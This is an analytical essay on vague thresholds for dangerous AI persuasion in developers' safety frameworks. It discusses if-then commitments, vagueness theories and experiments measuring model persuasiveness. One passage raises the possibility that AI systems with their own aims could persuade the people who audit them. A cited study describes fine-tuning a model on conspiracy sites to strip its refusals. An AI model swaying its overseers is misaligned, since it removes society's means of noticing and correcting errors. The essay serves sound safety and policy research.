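# Vague Thresholds for Dangerous AI Persuasion, and What Safety Commitments Can Rest on Them

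## Persuasion thresholds, if-then commitments and vagueness

A persuasion threshold is a level of persuasive ability at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards to a model. These thresholds come from the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in late 2023. In its framework, a company names capabilities of future models that could cause severe harm, explains how it will test for them, and commits to protective measures if a model has one. Most of these capabilities concern weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's first framework also covered persuasion, and Google DeepMind's current one covers harmful manipulation, its term for the risk that someone causes large-scale harm by misusing a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour.

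Persuasion fits this scheme awkwardly. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that is dangerously persuasive. Its current model argues about as well as an ordinary newspaper columnist, and the company released it without special precautions. Tests then show that talking with the next model changes people's opinions slightly more than talking with the old one did. Nobody at the company thought the old model was dangerous, and nobody can point to anything the new model does that the old one could not. The company still has to decide whether its promise applies, and in six months it will have to decide again about a model that is slightly more persuasive still.

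The staff may lack information about the new model, in which case more testing would help. But "dangerously persuasive" may also have no exact boundary for testing to find.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

The developer in this example has made an if-then commitment, an idea Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model's release or further development if they are not ready.

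Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the newsletter Transformer lists METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government among its pioneers. Karnofsky acknowledges that the name came from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also recommended if-then commitments in a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, according to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*. By the end of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

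If-then commitments are appealing partly because people can sign the same one even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year will expect the commitment to bring in serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away will expect it to require little more than some testing.

Karnofsky's main example, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, shows the parts of a commitment most clearly. The *danger* is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser, so that many more people could build a weapon of mass destruction. The *trigger* is the condition that sets off the promised measure. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire capability, here the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. In his notes he gives rough figures for a person with no deep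 expertise, who would have perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 per cent. Companies usually speak of a *capability threshold*, the level of a capability at which their framework calls for stronger safeguards.

No one can check this trigger directly, because the experiment would require volunteers to build a weapon. Developers therefore use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the danger, such as how many novices succeed at laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or how many biology questions the model answers correctly. The *test* is the procedure for measuring the proxy. The *response* is what the developer has promised to do, which in this example is to release the model only in a form from which a determined user cannot extract the advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

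Most tests are much easier than the task people fear, so failing one is more informative than passing it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide anyone through building a weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment paper allows for a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that a model is near the trigger, without waiting for proof that it is past it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, adds the idea of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Once a model passes that test, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and the developer should arguably act as if the model has it.

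The same paper proposes that the trigger for persuasion be an AI model that could "dramatically" raise the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. Researchers have already estimated the cost per changed vote of television advertising and canvassing. An expert in persuasion could design the best campaign that the model makes possible, and a randomised experiment could compare its cost per changed vote with these estimates. The danger is harder to measure than in the weapons case. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and he concedes that the manipulation of an election is hard to price. He is also unsure how companies should respond. If a company forbids political persuasion, the people who use its model for that purpose will mostly be those willing to break the rules or steal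 the model, so in some cases the best measure might be to let everyone use it.

Karnofsky cautioned that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents, which may be too hard to anticipate. He did not apply this caution to persuasion, but it is relevant there. If very persuasive software gradually misled the public, there might never be a single event to date, as there is with a weapon attack.

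### Two published thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded persuasion in four levels. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare among humans because it takes effort, as in a face-to-face conversation with a campaigner or a carefully produced podcast. Once a model can match some kind of human persuasion, however, it can produce that kind, and everything weaker, at "nearly zero-cost". OpenAI therefore defined a model's persuasive capability by the level of human persuasion that the model could produce cheaply and in quantity.

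| Level | What the model's content can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "a low-quality article" | Such articles are everywhere already and have little effect |
| Medium | "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a one-to-one conversation with an ordinary person | The effect resembles that of hiring a huge, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would help biased journalists, vote-drives and scammers |
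| High | "a country-wide change agent" | The model could greatly affect elections |
| Critical | "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | The model would exceed any human persuader and could serve as a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Because a model can produce persuasive text at almost no cost, it can be worrying without outdoing a skilled human. A Medium model argues no better than the average person, but it can produce far more arguments. The four levels measure only the strength of the persuasion, since volume is almost free at every level.

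OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or lower with their safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those that scored High or lower. Release therefore depended on the line between Medium and High, but the definition of High, unlike that of Medium, has no examples that a tester could use. It refers to a country-wide change agent, who might be a party leader, a preacher or the host of a popular television programme, and OpenAI gave no figure for the effect that such a person has. OpenAI did give a figure for hacking in the same document, where a model could reach Medium by cutting the time for key tasks by more than half. The company described all its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them. It moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025. By then, its recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates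 its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The framework sets *critical capability levels* (CCLs), which are capability thresholds tied to severe harm. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it. The outcome must also reasonably be "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels this level "exploratory". It says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that Google may change the level substantially.

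Google also sets a lower *alert threshold* for each CCL, which should give warning if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a plan, usually based on safeguards such as safety training and monitoring. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. For a model that reaches the manipulation CCL itself, Google recommends the lowest of the security levels it assigns to CCLs, arguing that the harm would unfold slowly and that society has ways to defend itself.

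OpenAI defined its threshold by comparing the model with human persuaders, while Google defines its threshold by an effect on people and a harm that follows from it. Neither definition includes a number. A company following OpenAI's approach can add one by choosing a *reference group*, the people or texts it compares the model with, and reporting a *percentile rank*, the share of that group that the model outperforms. Under Google's approach, the number would have to measure how much people's beliefs or behaviour change, and somebody would have to decide how much change is substantial.

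### What makes a threshold vague

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall, because his height is already known.

Many cases look borderline only because our methods of checking are poor. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, people cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese, so his mother calculates his body mass index to find out. The index will leave some cases in doubt, and a better method may settle some of those. A case is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle it. If a case of obesity were like that, we might suspect that the doubt comes from the concept of obesity rather than from how we measure it.

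A developer with a slightly more persuasive model may face either kind of case. It has to know which, because several problems look like vagueness but can be solved by ordinary means. One is uncertainty about a fact. The developer may not know whether its model would change the vote of one in fifty undecided people who talk with it before an election, but a large enough field experiment would answer that question.

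Measurement error is a fault in the instrument. A test on 400 people might show an average shift of 4 points on a 100-point opinion scale, and a repeat with 400 others might show 6, even though the model was the same. Larger samples would bring the two figures closer together. Some errors are not random. As the Carnegie Endowment paper points out, a model that seems to lack a capability may show it when testers prompt it differently or give it more tools, and a model that seems to have a capability may only have memorised similar tasks.

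A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings. "More persuasive than a human writer" might mean that the model's text shifted readers' opinions further, or that a panel of judges found it more convincing. A text could do well by one standard and badly by the other. The company removes the ambiguity by stating which it means.

Suppose the developer has dealt with all of this. It has said that it means changes of mind, it has tested the model on tens of thousands of people in the setting that matters, and every critic accepts that one conversation moves opinion by 5 points and that the effect is still there a month later. Because "substantial" is vague, people who know all these facts could still disagree about whether this is a substantial change in belief, or decline to answer, and no further experiment on the model would show who was right.

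Philosophers disagree about what explains vagueness. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has an exact boundary but we don't know where it is, a view that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls controversial. If Williamson is right, the developer is hardly better off, because no test it can run would reveal the boundary. The same encyclopedia also counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which a word's many precise meanings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two, because a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning he had in mind, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" in the same way. He can adopt that line for a purpose, and others will then judge it by how simple and useful it is and how well it fits the clear cases,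 rather than by whether it is true. A company can likewise decide that 5 points will count as substantial and give reasons for its choice, but it will not have discovered where substantial change begins.

In everyday speech, "vague" can also mean unspecific, and critics of safety frameworks often use it that way. When Karnofsky writes that "vague tripwires" leave much room for interpretation, his examples include phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", and part of his remedy is to describe a demanding test in detail. Detail removes much of this lack of specificity. If Google published its list of high-stakes contexts, for instance, nobody would have to guess what "identified" covers. Borderline cases are harder to eliminate. Even putting them in a grey zone raises the question of where that zone starts, just as it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when night does.

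### How much, and of what

So far the problem has been how large a change in opinion is large enough, which is a case of *vagueness of degree*. "Tall" and "bald" are the usual examples. But a word can also be vague because several features bear on whether it applies, and its meaning doesn't fix which of them count or how to weigh them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this distinction to the philosopher William Alston, who wrote about it in 1964, and to Arthur Burks, who had described "combination vagueness" in 1946. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* reports that Alston's example was religion. An activity that meets all the criteria for a religion is one, and an activity that meets none of them is not, but if it meets about half, the word neither applies nor fails to apply.

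"Dangerously persuasive" is vague in both ways. The features that might matter include the size of the change in belief, how long it lasts, whether people act on it, how many people the model can reach and at what cost. Karnofsky adds how the model persuades, which may be by giving true information, making false claims or presenting known facts in a new light. Suppose one model uses accurate figures to slightly shift millions of readers' views on a tax question, while another leaves nearly everyone unmoved but talks one lonely person in a thousand into handing over their savings. Measuring every feature exactly would not show which model is more dangerously persuasive, because that depends on how we weight the features.

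Both published thresholds have this problem. OpenAI's Medium level lists both the op-ed and the one-to-one conversation, although a model might match people at one and not the other. OpenAI's change agent presumably owes some of his influence to fame, allies and years of repetition, and it is unclear which of these a model would have to match. Google settles one question of combination by requiring a change in both beliefs and behaviour, so a model that changes only opinions does not qualify. But Google leaves to judgement how a modest change across many contexts compares with a drastic change in one, and it acknowledges that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective.

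The distinction matters because a number can fix only vagueness of degree. A company that writes "5 points" into its framework sets a precise threshold on one dimension, but it also decides, perhaps without noticing, that the other dimensions do not count. The opening example called the new model "slightly more persuasive", which assumes that the models can be ranked. If the new model changes opinions more but for a shorter time, there may be no answer to whether it is more persuasive.

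Where models can be ranked by persuasiveness, the small differences between them make a *sorites argument* possible. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never turns a child into an adult, so it seems to follow that a person 36,500 days old (about 100 years) is a child. Similarly, if the last model was not dangerously persuasive and the new one changes only one more mind in a thousand, the new one seems safe too, and so does every later model reached by equally small steps.

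A developer could escape this argument if persuasion had a *natural cutoff*, a point on the scale where the harm changes sharply. If the danger only rises by degrees, any percentile or number of points that a company picks could have been a little higher or lower. We would then have to ask whether that makes the choice arbitrary in a way that should trouble anybody, and what a promise of the form "if a model reaches this level, then we will do that" can still achieve without a sharp trigger.

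## Whether dangerous persuasion has a natural cutoff

The sorites argument starts with a long row of models, from one that can barely write a paragraph to one that can talk almost anyone into anything.

1. Persuasive power varies continuously, so we can fill in the row until each model is only slightly more persuasive than the one before it.
2. Expected harm varies continuously with persuasive power, so neighbouring models also differ only slightly in the harm we should expect from them.
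3. No small difference in expected harm separates a safe model from a dangerous one.
4. Therefore no cutoff between safe and dangerous models is natural.

We calculate a model's expected harm by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Premises 1 and 2 nearly establish the conclusion by themselves, because they leave no point at which the harm changes sharply. Premise 3 rules out one remaining possibility, that the word "dangerous" has a boundary where the harm barely changes. But premise 3 also implies that if the first model in the row is safe, so is the last, so something must be wrong with it as stated. Premises 1 and 2 are more modest, and we can check them against evidence.

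### How persuasiveness has grown

The most useful evidence on premise 1 comes from experiments that measure many models in the same way. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, such as immigration and veterans' healthcare. They showed each of 25,982 US adults a message by a model, a message by a human researcher, or no message, and then asked how far the person agreed with a position on the issue.

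A message from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Persuasiveness rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added the same amount, a little under 1 point. A model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were among the strongest models of the time and probably more than forty times as large. The researchers also tried curves with bends, but these predicted persuasiveness no better than the straight line. *PNAS* published the study the next year as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), without the earlier claim of a scaling law in the title.

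The researchers did find one apparent step in the data. They scored each model out of 3 for whether its messages were legible, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. They estimated that models scoring 2 or less persuaded nobody, and that persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once they adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer made a significant difference. There may therefore be a natural cutoff at the point where a model becomes able to write a coherent argument. This doesn't help a developer worried about dangerous persuasion, because the strongest models already had a perfect score in 2024, and a threshold there would include practically every chatbot on the market.

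A model has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation than in a 200-word message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

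Again, the relationship was a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A model trained with ten times the computing power moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve that could have followed a sudden rise, but it predicted the results no better than the line did.

Computing power mattered less than post-training, in which developers train an existing model further to shape how it behaves. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers assumed the two were the same size. The other gains in the table also come from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

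| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 (from the fitted line) |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 (from the fitted line) |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for developers' own versions |
| Further training of open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
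| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 points for the average combination.

The GPT-4o result complicates premise 1. Persuasiveness rose between two versions of one product by more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power, so a row of only actual releases may have large gaps. But the sorites argument only requires that models in the gaps could exist, and the same experiments suggest how to build them. A developer could vary the number of possible replies the second model chooses from, using two, three or twelve, for example.

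It could also vary how much information a model provides. In the *Science* experiments, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by limiting models to the message length and writing speed of expert debaters. The models then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and lost their advantage over the debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average persuasive effect rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of claims.

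Researchers disagree, however, about which methods work. Training on examples of successful persuasion did little in the *Science* experiments, but Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that it helped. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Most of the texts came from versions of one small model, which the researchers had first trained on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to persuade people. Training it further on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small gain. Another stage of training, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing.

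The effects of prompts are just as hard to predict. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The second experiment compared the share of people who took the chatbot's side with the share in a group that had no such conversation. Grok 4 raised the share by 12 percentage points, Gemini 3 by 15, GPT-5 by 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 19, with no obvious gap between a weak group and a strong one. But the order depended on the prompt. When simply asked to persuade, GPT-5 raised the share by 20 points and Claude by 17. When told to rely on information, using the prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, Claude raised it by 20 points and GPT-5 by only 11. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a model may not have a single rank for persuasiveness.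 A developer could rank models by their best result under any prompt, and GPT-5 and Claude would then be practically tied.

None of these researchers reports a level of training or prompting beyond which persuasiveness rises sharply. But the line in the *Science* paper rests on only 17 base models, so a modest jump could go unnoticed. An average can also hide a model that doesn't persuade most people but greatly influences a few. And the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign has to reach people who would rather do something else. Premise 1 is well supported for the average effect of text on survey participants, within the range of models tested, but applying it to much more persuasive models is an extrapolation.

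### Elections and the smoothing of risk

Even if persuasive power rises gradually, the harm might jump. A candidate who is 2 points behind and gains 1.9 points still loses, but if she gains 2.1 points she takes office with all its powers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that many decisions in society are contests like this, where rivals try to persuade the same people and the winner gets power or money.

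But a developer has to decide about a model before anyone votes, when nobody knows exactly how many votes a side needs. Suppose forecasters expect one side to lose by 2 points, and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If a persuasive model shifts the margin by x points in this side's favour, the final margin will be x − 2 plus the forecast error, and the side wins if this is above zero. Its probability of winning is Φ((x − 2)/3), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre.

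| Shift in the margin (x) | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 25% |
| 1 point | 37% |
| 2 points | 50% |
| 3 points | 63% |
| 4 points | 75% |

The rule for winning has an exact cutoff, but the risk follows a smooth curve. The curve is steepest at 2 points, where another tenth of a point adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of winning. By 8 points the side is already almost certain to win, and another tenth adds less than 0.2 percentage points. If the harm this side would do by winning is fixed, the model's expected harm follows the same curve, with no sudden jump.

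Experiments also don't measure the shift x directly. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. That result covers only people who talked with the chatbot, and most voters in an election will never do so. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in ten to talk with its chatbot, and one in twenty of those voters switches sides. Half a per cent of the electorate has then switched, which shifts the margin by 1 point.

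Timing matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the average effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If both campaigns have equally good models, x may also be close to zero, however persuasive those models are. So even a developer that knows exactly how persuasive its model is in a test will be unsure about x, and this extra uncertainty flattens the risk curve.

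A developer also sets one threshold for a model that people may use in many elections. If 100 contests had winning margins spread evenly from 0 to 20 points, and only the trailing side in each had the model, a 1-point shift in the margin would overturn about five results and a 2-point shift about ten. Each contest has a sharp cutoff, but the cutoffs differ, so the number of overturned results rises gradually as the shift grows.

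### Jumps that uncertainty does not remove

The election curve is smooth only because the forecasters are unsure of the margin. If we cut their standard deviation from 3 points to half a point, the trailing side's chance of winning rises from about 2 per cent with a 1-point shift to about 98 per cent with a 3-point shift. With no uncertainty, the curve becomes a step at exactly 2 points. A jump would therefore remain after averaging over unknowns, and would be a natural cutoff, if people knew precisely where it was and it was the same wherever the model was used. Elections are unlikely to have such a cutoff, since the margin to overcome differs each time.

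A smooth curve is also not very reassuring if models skip the steep part of it. A developer might release a model that could shift the margin by half a point, giving the trailing side a 31 per cent chance of winning, and then find that new post-training lets the next model shift it by 4 points, raising that chance to 75 per cent. Premise 2 would still be true, because a model in between was possible, but nobody would have built it and seen the warning.

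Social movements offer a stronger case for a jump, because one person's decision can set off another's. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known illustration in 1978. In a crowd of 100 people, one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to the last person, who needs to see 99. The whole crowd ends up rioting. But if just one person differed, and the one who needed to see one rioter needed to see two instead, the riot would stop with a single rioter. A model that made everyone slightly readier to act might likewise turn an isolated protest into a mass movement.

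As with elections, nobody knows each person's tipping point in advance, so the probability that a movement takes off can rise smoothly even though the movement itself either takes off or does not. But the curve may be far steeper than the one for an election. Suppose each person whom a model convinces goes on to convince r others, on average. As long as r is below 1, each person the model itself convinces leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) converts, including that person. That is 2 converts when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95. As r approaches 1, the total keeps growing, limited only by the number of people left to convince. A small improvement in persuasion therefore adds far more converts when r is just below 1 than when r is low. A movement that has taken off may also continue after the model is gone, so a developer can't safely find the steep region by releasing better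 and better models until something goes wrong.

Near-universal persuasion, as in OpenAI's Critical level, is even harder to treat as just a greater degree of ordinary persuasion. If a model changes one mind in ten, the other nine people can still object, investigate or vote the other way, but a model that could convince almost anyone could convince them too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with aims of their own could sway the people who audit them. Society would then lose its usual means of noticing and correcting mistakes.

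Some safeguards can weaken gradually as a model becomes more persuasive, with no sharp cutoff. Suppose a dangerous order needs the consent of five officials who decide independently, and a model convinces each of them with probability p. It convinces all five with probability p⁵, which is 3 per cent if p is 50 per cent, 33 per cent if p is 80 per cent, and 95 per cent if p is 99 per cent. Most of the weakening happens when p is already high.

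Someone who believes in a difference in kind could accept this calculation but object that it leaves out what matters. On this view, people who can no longer resist a model's persuasion have lost their independence, and a bad election result is not simply a smaller amount of the same loss. Uncertainty about margins doesn't answer this objection, which is about what should count as harm. Such a model may be impossible, since some theories of communication imply hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the *Science* paper. But if one is possible, there is a large difference between the far end of the row and the near end. That difference need not have a sharp boundary, just as a village and a city are different kinds of place although no single new house turns one into the other.

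The difference in kind may also lie in how a model persuades. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, and treats manipulation as harmful in itself, even when it fails. If this is right, a natural boundary might separate the two, and a model could cross it without becoming more persuasive. In the paper's experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed beliefs or behaviour. A threshold based on effect size would therefore be a poor way to find this boundary.

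This boundary may not be sharp. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted models offered evidence, as a rational persuader does, but they fitted about 37 checkable claims into a conversation, more than most people could examine in the time. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. This looks like a borderline case. We could call it rational persuasion because the model gives reasons, or manipulation because it gives them too fast for most people to assess.

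### Theories of vagueness and the faulty step

The case for a jump is therefore strongest for social tipping and near-universal persuasion, and weakest for a modest rise in a chatbot's average effect. Developers are making most of their decisions within that modest range, and premises 1 and 2 look about right there. Premise 3 then needs an answer, or the argument will extend to the far end of the row.

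We can number the models in the row from 0 to 100 and assume everyone agrees that model 0 is safe and model 100 is dangerous. Premise 3 is that if any model is safe, the next one is safe too. Denying this seems to commit us to the sharp boundary we could not find, because in ordinary logic, if model 0 is safe and model 100 is not, there must be a last safe model followed immediately by a dangerous one. Philosophers have three main ways of dealing with this problem, and each has different consequences for someone who has to set a threshold.

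*Epistemicists* such as Timothy Williamson accept the sharp boundary, so for them premise 3 is false at one exact place. In his book *Vagueness* (1994), Williamson explains why we can't find it. Suppose the last safe model is number 46. Somebody who judges model 46 to be safe is right, but if English speakers had used the word "safe" a little differently, the boundary would have fallen earlier and the same judgement would have been wrong. Williamson argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, and that a belief this close to being false is too lucky to count as knowledge. The last model we can know to be safe therefore comes some way before model 46.

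Because the boundary is hidden, an epistemicist who sets a threshold should stay well on the safe side of it, even though this will exclude some safe models. Many philosophers doubt that our loose use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. Even if it does, the boundary isn't a natural cutoff, because the expected harm from model 47 is hardly greater than that from model 46. Learning where the boundary is would teach us something about the word "safe" but nothing new about the models.

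*Supervaluationists* deny that there is one correct boundary. In the version Kit Fine developed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, all of which respect its clear cases. Suppose we could acceptably draw the line for "safe" anywhere between models 40 and 60. A statement is true if it holds wherever in that range we draw the line, false if it fails wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. So "model 30 is safe" is true, while "model 50 is safe" is neither true nor false.

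Premise 3 is then false, because every way of drawing the line makes some model the last safe one. But which model that is depends on where the line is drawn, so no particular model is definitely the last safe one. Critics find it strange that there could be a last safe model when no model is definitely it. The view does explain why premise 3 is so tempting, since nobody can point to the place where it fails.

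For a supervaluationist, a company can draws its line at 45 or 55 without misunderstanding the word, but not at 90. Within the acceptable range, the company can choose where to draw the line, but it has to apply that choice consistently. If it counts model 45 as dangerous, it must also count any model that is worse in every respect. Fine's theory preserves this kind of connection between borderline cases. Like any grey zone, the range has vague edges, and people may disagree about whether a company near one of them has used the word acceptably.

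*Degree theorists* hold that a statement can be partly true. "This model is safe" might be completely true of model 0, half true of model 50 and completely false of model 100, losing one hundredth of its truth at each step. Many degree theorists use a rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If the second half of an "if-then" statement is less true than the first half, the whole statement falls short of complete truth by the difference. So "if model 50 is safe, model 51 is safe" is 0.99 true, as is every other step in the argument. Each step seems fine because it is almost completely true, but over a hundred steps the small losses add up and take us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

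This suggests that a developer should increase its precautions as a model becomes more dangerous, with some extra monitoring at first and much stricter limits later. But some choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it), are all or nothing, so the developer still has to decide what degree of danger is too much. Critics add that a degree theorist has replaced one implausibly exact line with many, since she must explain why a statement is 0.46 true and not 0.47. A degree of truth is also different from a probability. If it is half true that model 50 is dangerous, that doesn't mean the model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, because someone who knew all its effects in advance might still call the statement half true.

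### Why small steps can make a large difference

Premise 3 is persuasive partly because it resembles the sensible claim that a developer would have trouble justifying different treatment for two models merely because one could shift an election by a tenth of a point more. It doesn't follow that the developer may treat any two models in the row alike, because the lack of a sharp boundary between neighbours doesn't rule out a difference between models that are far apart.

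In the election example, the range from no shift to a 4-point shift can be divided into 40 steps of a tenth of a point each. No step adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to the trailing side's chance of winning, and nobody could name the step at which the election came into danger. Together, though, the 40 steps raise that chance from 25 to 75 per cent. A company that approves its models one small step at a time could pass through the whole range without making a decision that looked reckless.

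Harm can add up across people in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues measured minor effects on individuals partly because minor harm to each person may amount to large-scale harm to a society. If a model with 100 million users led one in a thousand to make a bad financial decision, it would affect 100,000 people, but few users would know any of them.

Even with a smooth curve, a developer therefore has reasons to prefer some thresholds to others. In the election example, thresholds at a 1-point shift and a 1.1-point shift are about equally easy to defend, because the trailing side's chance of winning is 37 per cent at the first and 38 per cent at the second. A threshold at 8 points is much harder to defend, because a side that forecasters expected to lose would then have about a 98 per cent chance of winning.

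## What a percentile against human persuaders measures

Before releasing a model, a developer can't observe how far the model would shift the margin in real elections, so the developer needs a proxy. Human persuaders are an obvious comparison because people already have some idea of what a good one can do. OpenAI made this comparison for several of its models in 2024 and 2025 and reported the results as percentiles.

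### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

The test used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members. People post an opinion there with their reasons, and others try to change their minds. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". In OpenAI's example, the poster thinks guests should take off their shoes by default.

OpenAI (2025) describes the procedure in its system card for o3-mini, a safety testing report released with the model that January. The company collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies that people had written, then prompted its models to write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric. OpenAI gathered 3,000 evaluations and compared the grades.

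GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between 80 and 90 per cent, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results far above the 95th percentile. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published eight weeks earlier, had applied the phrase to any result above the 95th percentile. A model at the 96th percentile would therefore have counted as superhuman in December but perhaps not in January, since OpenAI didn't say how far above the 95th percentile a result had to be. Neither card makes the 95th percentile the boundary of the High level, which would have blocked a release. OpenAI treated test results as indicators, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed them before deciding on a level.

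The evaluators, who had not written the original posts, judged how persuasive a reply seemed. OpenAI does not report asking them whether the replies had changed their own minds. An evaluator who already thinks guests should keep their shoes on might give the top score to a reply that would not change the poster's mind.

It is hard to tell from a text whether it changed someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta on the forum with replies to the same posts that had not, and asked eight language models whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Human evaluators may do better, but they often disagree with one another. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people compared pairs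 of texts for persuasiveness, and their agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall ranking of the 22 contestants was still stable, so averaging many judgements can give a consistent result even when individual judgements conflict.

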